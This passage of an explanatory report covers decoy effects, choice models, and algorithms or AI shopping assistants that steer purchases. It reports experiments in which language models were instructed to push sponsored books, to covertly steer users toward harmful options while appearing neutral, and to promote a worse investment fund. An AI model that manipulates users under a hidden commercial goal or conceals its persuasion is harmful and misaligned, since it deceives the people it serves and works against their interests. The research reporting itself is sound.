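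The same paper considers additions that make groups agree or disagree more about the base options. Such additions can work even under logit, because a new option takes a different fraction of each group's choices. In the San Francisco commuting data, for example, the best way to bring city and suburban residents closer together on driving alone and public transit was to add cycling and walking. Tomlinson and Benson acknowledge that someone could use the method to create conflict, but they argue that this adds little risk because anyone who has the data and controls the options already has a lot of power over people's choices.

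### Designing a product that doesn't exist yet

When each pull belongs to a particular pair of products, a store can't calculate the effect of a product it has never listed. Tomlinson and Benson's later model, in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, solves this by working with attributes such as price and star rating. Let a_x be the list of option x's attributes, and let ā_S be the average of those lists across the menu. An option's value is

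u(x | S) = (θ + M ā_S) · a_x

where θ holds the usual weight on each attribute. Each entry in the table M gives the change in one attribute's weight when the menu's average on some attribute rises by one unit. With ten attributes, the model has 110 adjustable numbers, however many products the store sells. A seller could use it to choose the price and quality of a new product for its effect on the others.

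In hotel data, the model showed that people who saw more hotels on sale were willing to pay more. Tomlinson and Benson suggest that seeing many "on sale" tags may make people feel better about choosing an expensive hotel. They present this as a hypothesis for experiments to test, but a program that maximized revenue could act on the pattern even if the explanation was wrong.

The formula is a poor guide to decoys because an added option affects the others only by changing the menu's averages, whether or not one of them dominates it. In the Duke experiment, Beer A was rated 50 points and Beer B 70. If people care less about quality when average quality is lower, a pattern the paper links to asymmetric dominance, adding a $1.80 beer rated 40 helps Beer A by lowering the average from 60 to 53.3. A $1.80 beer rated 10 would lower it to 43.3 and so have two and a half times the effect. Under this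 formula, as under the range rule, the worst beer available would be the strongest decoy, which doesn't match the Duke results.

### Menus that earn the most

Operations researchers have long studied *assortment optimization*, the problem of choosing which products to offer to earn the most revenue. Under logit, the best menu always consists of every product that earns at least some threshold amount, so a store with n products has to check only about n menus. In the blender example, the store would earn the most if it stopped selling A, since everyone would then buy something that earned 30. Realistic models avoid this result by including the option to buy nothing.

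Newer research covers models that can break regularity. Berbeglia, Suzuki and Tam (2026), in *Assortment optimization under the perception-adjusted Luce model*, study a model in which shoppers consider products in groups, starting with the most noticeable. The chance that a shopper picks a product from the current group is that product's weight divided by the total weight of everything on the menu, including products she hasn't reached yet. If she picks nothing, she moves on to the next group, or leaves if there are no more groups.

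Suppose a prominent product has a weight of 8, a less prominent one has a weight of 2, and leaving without buying has no weight. The prominent product takes 80 percent of shoppers, the other takes 4 percent, and 16 percent buy nothing. Adding a third product that also has a weight of 2, and that shoppers consider last, raises the total weight from 10 to 12. Fewer shoppers then take the prominent product, so more of them reach the second one, and its share rises to 5.6 percent. The added product gets 4.6 percent, so it is hardly a decoy, and the share who buy nothing rises to 23 percent.

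*Assortment Optimization under the Sequential Multinomial Logit Model* (2017) lists the attraction and compromise effects among the patterns that such models can reproduce. In this example, though, the second product gains because it comes later in the order, whether it is better or worse than the product the store added.

Berbeglia and colleagues prove that there is always a best menu that sets a separate revenue threshold for each group of products and offers everything above it. With three groups of ten products each, a store would have to check 1,331 menus instead of more than a billion. The store also never needs to offer a product while leaving out a higher-earning one from the same group. Under this model, the best menu gives no special role to a cheap, unattractive decoy, even though regularity fails. Whether a program picks decoys therefore depends on the kind of context effect its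 model includes, as well as on the data.

Neural networks require fewer assumptions about the form of these effects. *Modeling Choice via Self-Attention* (2023) points out that a model with a value for each option and pulls between options is equivalent to a network with no hidden layers. Adding hidden layers lets D's effect on B depend on what else is on the page. *Diffusion-Based Data-Driven Assortment Optimization* (2026) describes networks that take a list of available products and calculate the probability that a customer will choose each one. But one of its simulated markets consists of five types of customer with fixed tastes, so no decoy could work there. A method could do very well in that market and still be unable to find decoys that work on real shoppers.

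### The data a steering system would need

Researchers from Adobe and two universities have proposed using models of this kind in recommenders. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, they called for recommenders to model the decoy effect and wrote that such systems would be able to "exploit human deviations from perfect rationality". They wanted both sellers and consumers to benefit. They didn't build such a system, and they wrote in 2020 that the technology didn't exist in industry. Elsewhere in the paper, they measure success by how many recommendations people accept, and a decoy could raise that number whether or not it helped anyone.

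To estimate pulls, a store needs more than sales records. It needs to know every option on each menu and what the person picked, or whether she left. The menus also have to vary in size, because Seshadri and colleagues prove that no number of choices from menus of a single size can determine the pulls. Suppose people who see options a, b and c choose them 80, 10 and 10 percent of the time. Under logit, a would get 89 percent if only a and b were offered. If the model includes pulls, the same data are consistent with any split between a and b.

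A store that always shows three products could learn whether B sells better beside D than beside some other product, but not whether B would sell better with no third product. Analysts can get a single answer by adding a penalty for large pulls, as Seshadri and colleagues did with 3,355 choices in which people always saw three nature photographs. That answer depends on the penalty, because other explanations fit the data equally well.

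Smaller effects take more data to detect. A store that randomly showed people A and B either with or without D would need roughly 100 buyers on each menu to have a good chance of detecting a pull of 0.8, and about 3,000 for a pull of 0.14. Testing 1,000 possible decoys separately for a pull that small would take millions of buyers, which only a very large platform could manage. A system needs less data if it assumes that similar products have similar pulls. Seshadri and colleagues do this by giving each product two short lists of numbers, one for how it affects other products and one for how they affect it. With two entries in each list, a model of 1,000 products has about 4,000 numbers instead of nearly a million.

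A store can also use old records to estimate how well a new way of choosing menus would perform. In the method that the Adobe researchers describe, each recorded visit gets the weight

(probability that the new system shows this menu) / (probability that the old system showed it)

If the old system showed a menu once in 1,000 visits and the new one would always show it, each of those visits counts 1,000 times. A log of 100,000 visits contains only about 100 useful ones. If the old system never showed the menu, the log contains no useful visits, so this method can't produce an estimate. A model of pulls can still produce one, but only by assuming that people respond to the new menu in the same way as to the old ones.

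### Why a designed menu may disappoint

Researchers usually test a choice model by hiding some recorded choices and checking how well the model predicts them. The hidden choices come from the same kinds of menus as the rest, so good results show that the model works on menus like those. A program that searches for the most profitable menu will often pick an unusual one, on which the model has had little testing.

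The search also tends to select decoys whose pull is overestimated. Suppose a store has 1,000 possible decoys for B, and none of them has any effect. If the estimates of their pulls have a typical error of 0.2, the highest estimate will be about 0.65 by chance alone. In the blender example, a decoy with that pull would raise B's share to 53 percent. If the store listed this one, B's share would instead fall slightly, to 37 percent. Each of these decoys appears on few recorded menus, so the errors may hardly affect the model's average accuracy, but the program picks the menu where the error is largest.

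More data reduces random errors but doesn't correct a formula with the wrong shape, such as one in which a worse decoy always has a stronger effect. It also doesn't remove the influence of whatever the old system used to decide who saw which menu. People may also react differently once decoys become common. D's effect is a fixed number in the model, but in the film experiment, decoys in personalized lists made people less likely to choose anything.

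A store could catch most of these errors by showing the chosen menu to a random half of new visitors before adopting it. The test would show whether the menu raised profit, but not whether people liked what they bought. A store that can run many such tests may not need a model of choice, since it could try different menus and keep the ones that raise profit.

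## Could a system learn to place decoys by trial and error?

A store whose software keeps whichever menus earn the most could end up using decoys without anyone planning it. How likely this is depends on how the software learns and on how much a decoy adds to the store's earnings compared with another item in its place.

### Three routes to a decoy

A program can learn to place decoys by trial and error, even if its designer never intended them and it has no model of how people choose. It tries different menus, records what each one earns and repeats the most profitable, so a decoy stays on the page because pages that included it made more money. A designer can also place a decoy deliberately, by putting an inferior product beside the one they want to sell. In a third case, the designer asks only for profit, but the program has a model of how the options on display affect people's choices,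 and it calculates that adding an inferior blender would raise sales of an expensive one.

A designer who plans a decoy may leave a memo describing it, and a fitted model contains numbers for how much each product increases another's sales. A program that learned by trial and error might hold only a list of menus and the average profit from each, so its owners may not know that any of the products works as a decoy.

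The routes can also overlap, as when a designer decides to use a decoy and has a program find the best one. Most experiments on learned steering are mixed in this way, because the researchers chose which option the program would steer people toward.

### An algorithm that adjusts a decoy

Kaptein, Van Emden and Iannuzzi (2016), in *Tracking the decoy*, built a program that changes one attribute of a decoy in small steps to search for the value that leads the most people to choose the target. They borrowed the method from lock-in amplifiers, which physicists use to detect faint signals in a lot of noise.

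One of their tests was a version of the beer problem. The target cost $7.80 and had a rating of 50, and the competitor cost $8.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy also cost $7.80, and the program controlled its rating. In outline, it worked like this:

1. Start with a central rating x₀, such as 30.
2. Show each new person a decoy rated slightly above or below the center, following a wave, x(t) = x₀ + A cos(ωt). The height of the wave, A, was 7 points for the beers, so the rating moved between 23 and 37.
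3. Record y = 1 if the person picks the target and y = 0 otherwise, and multiply y by cos(ωt).
4. Add up the results over enough people to cover complete waves. The experiment used a setting of 150.
5. Move the center by this total multiplied by a small number, the learning rate, and start again.

The multiplication gives a positive weight to choices made when the decoy's rating was above the center and a negative weight to those made when it was below. If the target does equally well in both cases, the weights cancel out. If it does better beside a worse decoy, the total is negative and the program lowers the rating. For small waves, the total over T people is about

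Σ y cos(ωt) ≈ (T × A / 2) × f′(x₀)

where f(x) is the probability that people pick the target when the decoy's rating is x, and f′ is the slope of f. (The paper's derivation has a stray minus sign, but its rule for moving the center is correct.)

Suppose that taking one point off the decoy's rating adds half a percentage point to the target's share. The total over 150 people should then be about −2.6. Chance typically shifts it by about 4 in either direction, so roughly a quarter of the totals would have the wrong sign. The program needs a lot of people, but it doesn't need a formula for how they choose. It can also follow the best position if that changes over time. It relies on the target's share having a single peak, because a program that only climbs could otherwise stop at a lower one.

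Kaptein and colleagues recruited 7,125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 40 cents each. Participants made choices about laptops, hotels, beer, orange juice and subscriptions to *The Economist*. A group of 506 people saw only the target and the competitor, and 1,467 saw decoys with random values. The program controlled the decoys for two other groups of about 2,550 people each, starting from different values in each group.

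The program moved the decoys toward the positions that had worked best in the random group. For beer and orange juice, the decoys from earlier experiments were already fairly well placed. The laptop decoy worked better with less memory than in the original, and the print-only subscription worked better at more than $125, which made it more expensive than print and online access together. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that badly placed decoys probably explain why some experiments failed to replicate.

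Position can't be the whole explanation. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan found a large effect with the print subscription at $125, but Frederick and colleagues found none with the same offer. The new experiment described almost everything in numbers, so it doesn't show whether decoys work when people judge products by sight. In two of three further choices that nobody had tried to replicate, changing the decoy made no difference at any value.

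Some of the decoys were also not decoys in the strict sense. The orange juice decoy started out cheaper than its target. The hotel decoy cost $119 a night, $10 less than its target, so the target didn't dominate it however far away it was. Someone who wanted the cheapest room could reasonably pick the $119 hotel, and moving it further away would send some of those people to the target simply because their first choice had become worse. To show an attraction effect, the target's share therefore has to rise as the decoy moves and also exceed its share with no decoy. With 506 people, that baseline is uncertain by about 4 points either way.

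The gains may be modest as well. Kaptein and colleagues present them as curves and mention a change of "multiple percentage points" for the beers. Nobody in the experiment had to buy anything. They do show that a program can tune a decoy without any theory of why decoys work, but people had already chosen the target, supplied the inferior option, picked the attribute to vary and told the program what counted as success.

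### Practice on simulated people

The program used more than 2,500 people to adjust a single number for each product. A program choosing among thousands of menus would need far more people, unless it could first train on a simulation.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this with simpler tasks. They trained a *recurrent neural network*, which keeps a running summary of past events, on records of people doing a task, so that it could predict what each person would do next. They then held this model fixed and trained a second program, the *adversary*, to steer it. The adversary received a reward whenever the model did what the researchers wanted, and its training ran for up to a million steps. The researchers then tested the adversary on new people.

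| Task | People imitated | People tested | What the adversary controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Which squares would pay on each turn | 70% of choices went to the target square |
| Pressing a key for one shape but not another | 770 | 139 | When the rarer shape appeared | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 with random timing |
| Investing with a partner | 232 | 209 and 155 | How much the partner repaid | The partner earned more, or the two earned more equal amounts, depending on the goal |

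In the first task, people chose between the squares 100 times and got one cent whenever their choice paid. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 payments to each square, so it couldn't favor the target by giving it more. It put payments on the target when a person was likely to pick it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to pick that one, so people rarely saw those payments. Some people went straight back to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing, and the adversary used those turns to place a payment on the square they had just left.

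In the investment game, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could pass some of them to the adversary. The amount passed tripled, and the adversary decided how much to send back. When the researchers rewarded the adversary for its own earnings, it repaid a lot in the early rounds, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. When they rewarded it for equal earnings, it narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings.

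Nobody programmed these tactics, so a system that starts with only a goal and a realistic imitation of people can find ways to exploit people, but the result depends heavily on the imitation. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards. This adversary steered a program that used the formula to the target option in 73 percent of choices, but it did so in only 58 percent of choices with the imitation of people.

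All three tasks had a fixed set of actions, and the adversary changed payments, timing or repayments rather than adding an option. A store could apply the same procedure to menus by training a model on its sales records to imitate a customer, then testing millions of menus on that imitation. But the imitation, like a fitted choice model, would be unreliable on menus unlike those in the records. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method and kept their networks small partly to limit it.

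### Choice engineering

The task with two squares came from a competition. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) defined *choice engineering* as the use of quantitative models to shape what people choose, and invited other researchers to test it against psychological rules of thumb. Entrants had to place the 25 payments for each square so that people picked one particular square as often as possible. They could fix the placement in advance, in one of about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways, or submit a program that adapted it to each person.

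In simulations with a Q-learning program in place of a person, a simple schedule that rewarded choices of the target early and choices of the other square late led the program to choose the target 55 percent of the time. A schedule designed for Q-learning raised this to 64 percent, and an adaptive version raised it to 70 percent. Schedules that Dan and Loewenstein designed for a different model of learning got only 53 and 52 percent, less than the simple schedule.

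The organizers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the most effective schedule came from CATIE, a model that combines several habits people have when they learn from experience. It clearly beat schedules based on intuition. This ranking must cover only schedules fixed in advance, because the overall winner of the competition was a program called RaCaS, which its designers based on an idea about people rather than a fitted model.

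*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) explains that RaCaS at first rewarded every second click on the target square, then every third, and so on, so that people could work out the pattern. A click on the other square interrupted the pattern. Among the 262 people who faced RaCaS, 69.8 percent of choices went to the target. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by the winning team, adds that the team's best fixed schedule, also based on intuition, got about 64 percent and did not differ significantly from the winning fixed schedule. This weakens the university's claim that models beat intuition.

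The adversary trained by Dezfouli and colleagues also got 70 percent. The two experiments used different groups of people, so the comparison isn't a fair one, but the trained program had no obvious advantage over a method based on a good idea about human habits. The steering also lowered people's earnings. People who faced RaCaS collected about 25 payments on average, no more than they would have got by clicking at random, while those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28.

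*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, studied how this kind of steering changes people's behavior. They fitted very small networks to choices in the square and key-pressing tasks and looked for *fixed points*, the states a network settles into if the same thing keeps happening. For a choice that goes unrewarded, the fixed point moved from −0.24 without an adversary to +1.11 with one. If these are log-odds of making the same choice again, as the units suggest, the probability of staying with an unrewarded option rose from about 44 to 75 percent when people were steered.

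George and colleagues could partly predict from people's earlier behavior who would be susceptible (r = −0.60), and 36 percent of people resisted. They propose that auditors fit such a network to each user's records and treat an unusual shift in the fixed point as evidence of manipulation. But a real change in what an option is worth might also shift the fixed point. The method also relies on changes over a series of rewards, so it might not detect a decoy on a page that someone visits once.

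### What an unintended decoy requires

Researchers rewarded the programs in these experiments for steering people. A program rewarded only for clicks or profit would have to learn on its own that steering people increases its reward, and it could do so only under several conditions.

To learn to place decoys, a system would have to score whole menus. A recommender that scores each product by its own sales will rank a decoy near the bottom, since hardly anyone buys it. In the earlier blender example, D takes 1.3 percent of sales even though it raises B's share by 19 percentage points. The system would need to compare what the whole page earns with and without D, or credit D with some of B's sales in another way. With 1,000 products and three places, there are about 166 million possible menus. The system can't try them all, so it has to estimate a menu's earnings from those of similar menus.

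The program's reward would also have to depend on which product people choose. A program rewarded for profit gains if a decoy moves someone from A to a higher-margin B. A program rewarded for clicks gains from that move only if a click on B is worth more than a click on A, as can happen with sponsored products. If every choice is worth the same, a decoy increases the reward only if people who would have chosen nothing now choose a product. The flight experiment found no sign of that, and neither did Frederick and colleagues when they let picnickers decline the subscriptions.

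Even then, the decoy has to earn more than a good product would in the same place. Suppose the store could offer blender C, which is just as appealing and profitable as B. Under logit, 54.8 percent of buyers would pick B or C, and the average profit would be 20.96, compared with 17.55 for A and B alone. D would earn more than C only if its pull on B were greater than about 0.67, which would raise B's share by nearly 16 percentage points, more than twice the average gain in the Duke experiment. A program that maximizes profit will therefore usually choose a second good product over a decoy, if it has one to offer.

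The program also has to try the decoy. A program that always shows what has sold well may never do so. Suppose a store has 1,000 candidates for a third product and shows a random one to 1 percent of its visitors. D would then appear once in every 100,000 visits. Detecting a pull of 0.14 takes about 3,000 buyers who have seen D, so the store would need 300 million visits even if everyone bought something. It could save time by dropping weak candidates early, as the organizers of the choice engineering competition did with weak schedules. But a decoy with a small effect may look weak in the early results and be dropped too.

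A small effect is harder still to detect when most visitors buy nothing. In the flight experiment, about 4 percent of users picked either of the two recommended flights. Suppose a decoy on such a site raised the target's share of those choices from 50 to 53.6 percent, the share that Rath and colleagues found with stars. A designer who compared sales of the target and the competitor would need roughly 74,000 visitors on each menu to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If the two products earned profits of 30 and 10, a program that used only profit per visitor would need about 360,000, because chance differences in how many people buy anything at all would obscure the shift from one product to the other.

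A program can choose a menu without waiting for statistical proof. If it keeps whichever menu has the higher average so far, it may adopt a working decoy early, but it will also adopt inferior products that don't work as decoys. An inferior product on a page is therefore poor evidence that the program has learned anything about decoys.

Finally, a decoy raises profit only if it doesn't drive away too many buyers. In the blender example, moving 3.6 percent of buyers from A to B adds 0.72 to the average profit. The store loses that gain if about 4 percent of its buyers leave because of the decoy. This could happen, since Mousavi and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose nothing when a personalized film list contained a decoy. If the program's data include these departures, it will drop the decoy. But if people buy today and don't come back next month, a program that counts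 only today's profit will keep it.

### Where this could happen

Searches of published research and public web pages up to October 2026 found no deployed recommender shown to have learned to use decoys unprompted. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the searches couldn't cover companies' internal experiments, and a company with a profitable page has little reason to check whether a product on it acts as a decoy. The dominated monitors that Mo and colleagues found on Amazon and JD.com don't count as examples, because a long list of similar products will place some inferior ones beside better ones by chance.

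A large recommender is unlikely to find decoys often by accident, because many good products compete for each place and most visitors buy nothing. The field evidence adds to the doubt, since the flight experiment found no reliable effect even from a decoy that the site had chosen on purpose.

A page with three or four subscription plans is a more promising place for a system to learn to use decoys. Every visitor sees the whole menu, the plans may earn very different profits, and adding a plan doesn't push a better product off the page. Testing ten versions of a third plan on 3,000 buyers each would take around 30,000 buyers, which a medium-sized business could get. In most such tests, though, a person writes the plans, so if one of the ten is plainly worse than another plan, somebody has probably thought about why it is there.

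A program that sets prices could learn to place a decoy with less help. Suppose the ice cream shop that sells one scoop for $3 and three for $4.50 starts out selling two for $3.50. A program that changes the middle price a few cents at a time and tracks the shop's total profit could end up at $4, the price that makes two scoops a decoy. It wouldn't need to add a product or have any concept of a decoy, and the method of Kaptein and colleagues requires this kind of small change. They expected "self-optimizing decoys" to become a useful addition to online pricing. The program might still get stuck below $4 if each small increase drove away people who wanted two scoops before it persuaded anyone to buy three.

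## What do AI shopping assistants do to the options people see?

An AI shopping assistant, a chatbot that finds and recommends products, can pick the products people see, choose which attributes to compare and write the descriptions. It may therefore control the whole set of options, while the ice cream shop's program changes only the price of two scoops.

### From a request to a shortlist

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built an assistant that recommends e-books. It worked in four steps:

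1. A shopper asked for something, such as novels about World War II.
2. A *language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turned the request into a search query. It could rephrase the request or add keywords.
3. A search program compared the query with the title, authors, genres and description of each of 5,495 books and returned the five closest matches.
4. The model displayed those five books in a row that the shopper could swipe through. In some versions, it also wrote a description of each one.

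The assistant's search query already rules out many options. If someone asks for "something light" to read, the model decides whether to search for comic novels or short romances, and she won't see what the other search would have found.

The model in this experiment had to show all five books in the order it received them. An assistant without that rule can choose which products to show and in what order. From 20 suitable blenders, it could make 1,140 different shortlists of three. People using the flight aggregator could scroll past the recommendations to dozens of other flights, but someone who relies on a chatbot's shortlist sees only what is on it, much like a participant in a laboratory experiment on decoys.

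The choice of attributes can also determine which options look dominated. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked people to imagine choosing a fitness tracker to use with an iPhone, on a budget of $150. Their four options included these details:

| Tracker | Price | Battery life | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 | 7 days | Works best with Android phones |
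| B | $130 | 10 days | No reviews, and available only by pre-order from the seller |
| C | $160 | 8 days | Over budget |
| D | $120 | 7 days | Main features require a $5 monthly subscription |

An assistant could create a decoy among these trackers without adding a product or writing anything false, by comparing only price and battery life. Tracker C would then be worse than B on both, but its battery lasts longer than D's, so C would be a decoy for B against D. If the comparison included reviews, C would no longer be worse than B on everything, because B has no reviews. The researchers modeled B on online scams but didn't plan C as a decoy, and everyone in their experiment saw full descriptions of all four trackers. Nobody has tested whether comparing only price and battery life would sell more of B.

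### The Princeton experiments

Salvi and colleagues at Princeton University used their bookstore to measure how far an assistant can steer people toward sponsored products. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book, which the participants expected to receive. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Each person in the chat conditions used one of five models, three American (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

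| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | People | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Put them at the top of each page of results | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Put them first in the row, with neutral descriptions | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Put them first, and the model urged people to choose them | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
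| Chat, labeled persuasion | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | The model urged people without letting them notice | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

Putting sponsored books first in the chat had little effect by itself. People chose one about 7 percentage points more often than the 20 percent expected from random picks, and chat placement did not differ significantly from ordinary search. Instructing the model to persuade people added another 34 points, and the five models did not differ significantly from one another.

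The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard errors allow for a drop of about 12 points, though, so the labels may have helped. The comparison is also not strictly randomized, because the researchers tested unlabeled persuasion in January and the labels in February. It is safer to conclude that the labels left most of the effect intact than that they did nothing.

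The models mostly steered people through their descriptions. They used superlatives or emotional language almost exclusively for sponsored books, and they tied those books to the shopper's stated tastes much more often than other books. Their descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. They rarely made outright false claims. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. This predicted choices better than any form of praise did, but the researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the link may partly reflect differences between the conversations.

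In the concealed condition, the instructions required descriptions of similar length, which removed part of this advantage. This makes it hard to tell how much of the lost persuasion came from the models' efforts to avoid notice and how much came from the length rule.

None of this requires a decoy. If a shopper likes five books equally, logit gives each a 20 percent chance. The sponsored book's chance rises to 61.2 percent if its own value exceeds the others' by

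ln(4 × 0.612 / 0.388) = 1.84

Praising one book and talking down the other four could produce that gap without any book affecting the appeal of another. The tactic closest to a decoy was *negative contrast*, which compared one recommended book unfavorably with another. It was not among the three strongest predictors of choosing a sponsored book. The experiments test placement and persuasion. To detect an attraction effect, the researchers would have had to offer the same two books with and without a third.

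Participants could also exchange their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion created real conviction. But the offer tests only whether participants valued the book at more than a dollar, not whether they would have preferred a different one. Most took the dollar even though the average book in the catalog cost $7.40, so many evidently didn't care much which book they got, which probably made them easier to persuade. People choosing a television with their own money may resist more.

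The researchers then told people which books were sponsored and let them reconsider. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 3.2 points with chat placement and hardly changed with search.

### Assistants with hidden goals

The books in the Princeton catalog came from lists of readers' favorites, so a persuaded shopper may still have chosen a good book. Sabour and colleagues studied assistants that promote bad options. Each of their 233 participants considered three situations, which were either purchases or emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four from 1 to 10, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

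The assistants ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had information about each participant's personality. One had instructions to help, and another to steer people away from the good option and toward one harmful option while appearing neutral. The second assistant's instructions offered it 100 points if the participant picked that option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the good one. The points existed only in the instructions, and nobody trained the model to earn them. A third assistant had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

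In the purchase scenarios, people's favorite changed for the worse in 61 percent of cases with the assistant that had only a hidden goal, 60 percent with the one that also had a list of tactics, and 28 percent with the helpful assistant. These figures count a switch from one harmful option to another as a change for the worse, which helps explain why the helpful assistant's figure is so high. The average rating of the option promoted by the assistant with only a hidden goal rose from 5.5 to 7.0, while the same options rose from 5.5 to 5.7 with the helpful assistant. Nobody had to buy anything, so these are changes in what people said they preferred.

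The list of eleven tactics included flattery, false urgency, guilt and invented evidence, but not decoys or comparisons between options. The assistants also couldn't add a decoy, because the researchers had fixed the four options. The nearest tactic was *diverting*, or drawing attention away from an important drawback, for example by suggesting that the user leave price aside for now. The assistant with the list used diverting in 23 percent of its messages about purchases. If diverting makes people ignore an option's weak attribute, it could make that option look dominant, as in the comparison of price and battery life. Sabour and colleagues didn't measure whether it had this effect.

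### Selling the dominated option

A seller who uses a decoy relies on people seeing that it is worse than the target. A chatbot can also persuade people to buy the worse option itself. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that follow the same index but charge different fees. If a person pays x into a fund each period, with a fee of β on each payment and a final fee of α on the total, her final balance is

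(x − β) × (1 − α) × (the index's growth over the whole plan)

Both funds grow at the same rate, so which one leaves her with more money depends on x, the size of each payment, and not on the market. Suppose fund A charges $1 per payment and 10 percent of the balance at the end, while fund B charges $5 and 2 percent. Before growth, someone who pays in $20 each time keeps $17.10 of it in A and $14.70 in B. Someone who pays in $100 keeps $89.10 in A and $93.10 in B. The funds break even at $50. Each fund has one lower fee, so the choice looks like a trade-off even though one fund dominates the other.

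A GPT-5 mini chatbot instructed to promote the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by 23.6 percentage points, compared with people who had no advice. When instructed to promote the worse fund, the chatbot lowered the share choosing the better one by 29.3 points. Presenting the chatbot as the service of a bank with a financial interest in the decision made no significant difference. People paid a commission for their advice also steered investors toward the worse fund, but the bank's chatbot reduced the share choosing the better fund by 13.6 points more.

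This matters for decoys because people often fail to notice dominance, as the diamond sales suggested. An assistant could point out that one diamond is both smaller and more expensive than another, which might make a decoy work much better than on an ordinary page. It could also leave out the comparison when it is promoting the inferior product.

A model's wording can change people's decisions even when nobody gives it a sales goal. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, customers were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries made the reviews sound more positive. A test of a decoy in a chat therefore has to keep the other products' descriptions the same, because a change in sales could otherwise come from the wording rather than the decoy.

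### Menus written by a language model

A brief search up to October 2026 found no experiment in which a language model with a seller's goal picks the options shoppers see or designs the price tiers itself. Whether such a model would use decoys, and whether they would work, is untested.

These models can easily write the tiers. For *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude generated five options for each product, gradually rising in price. The study used them to test other language models acting as shoppers, and Claude's task was not to sell any particular option. Such models' training text almost certainly includes accounts of decoy pricing, so a model told to sell the middle tier might well produce a decoy. A company could also let its assistant find one by trial and error.

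It is less clear that decoys would help. They backfired in the personalized film lists, and a shortlist that answers a shopper's request is at least as personal. Explaining that the inferior product was included for comparison might protect the assistant's reputation, but it might also make the product easier to ignore.

### Who pays for the recommendation

Companies have a growing incentive to steer people. Salvi and colleagues point out that language models are expensive to train and run, and that advertising can help cover the cost. They cite OpenAI's announcements that it introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in 2025 and was testing ads there in 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called ads a last resort. Amazon, Walmart and eBay have also introduced shopping assistants.

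An assistant's owner can earn money in several ways, which create incentives for different kinds of steering. If an advertiser pays to have a product shown, the owner earns the fee whatever the shopper picks. If the advertiser pays only for clicks or sales, the owner gains by moving people to the sponsored product. An owner who earns a commission on every sale gains by moving people to more expensive products, even if none of them is sponsored. A store that runs its own assistant has the same reason as any seller to favor products with high margins.

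An assistant that earns 5 percent of each sale would make $3 on a $60 blender and $5 on a $100 one. A decoy that moves 3.6 percent of buyers to the expensive blender would add about 7 cents per buyer. Persuasion that moves 34 percent, as in the Princeton bookstore, would add 69 cents. The smaller shift comes from the experiment with stars and the larger one from people choosing free books, so neither is a forecast for blenders. But an owner willing to let the assistant persuade people would have little need for decoys. Decoys might appeal more to an owner who forbids exaggerated claims, because they can work even if every description is accurate.

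Keeping search results unsponsored would therefore remove only some of these incentives. Advertisers could no longer buy a place on the shortlist, but the assistant's owner could still earn more from some sales than from others, and the model could still select which attributes to compare. Greubel and colleagues describe separate tests in which commercial incentives led language models to favor more expensive sponsored products or obscure the conflict of interest.

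An assistant can also learn more about a person from conversation than from clicks. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes a chatbot that researchers built to work ads into its replies, using what people revealed as they talked. For instance, someone who asks for quick weeknight recipes may be a working parent. An assistant could use the same information to guess which two products a person is deciding between, then show a decoy that makes one of them look better.

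## When does arranging options become manipulation, and what does the law forbid?

Suppose a store sells blender A for $60 and blender B for $100. It then adds blender D, which also costs $100 and has a motor stronger than A's but weaker than B's. Hardly anyone buys D, but sales of B go up. The store lists every price and describes every motor accurately, and people who want A can still buy it. If a salesman had got the same result by inventing a fault in A, most people would readily call that manipulation. It is harder to say whether the store has done anything wrong and, if so, what.

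*Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) points out that no way of presenting options on a screen is entirely neutral, because designers always have to put them in some order. A store therefore can't avoid influencing its customers, but some kinds of influence are less acceptable than others. A doctor has to mention one treatment first, but it would still be wrong for her to choose the order by how much each treatment pays her.

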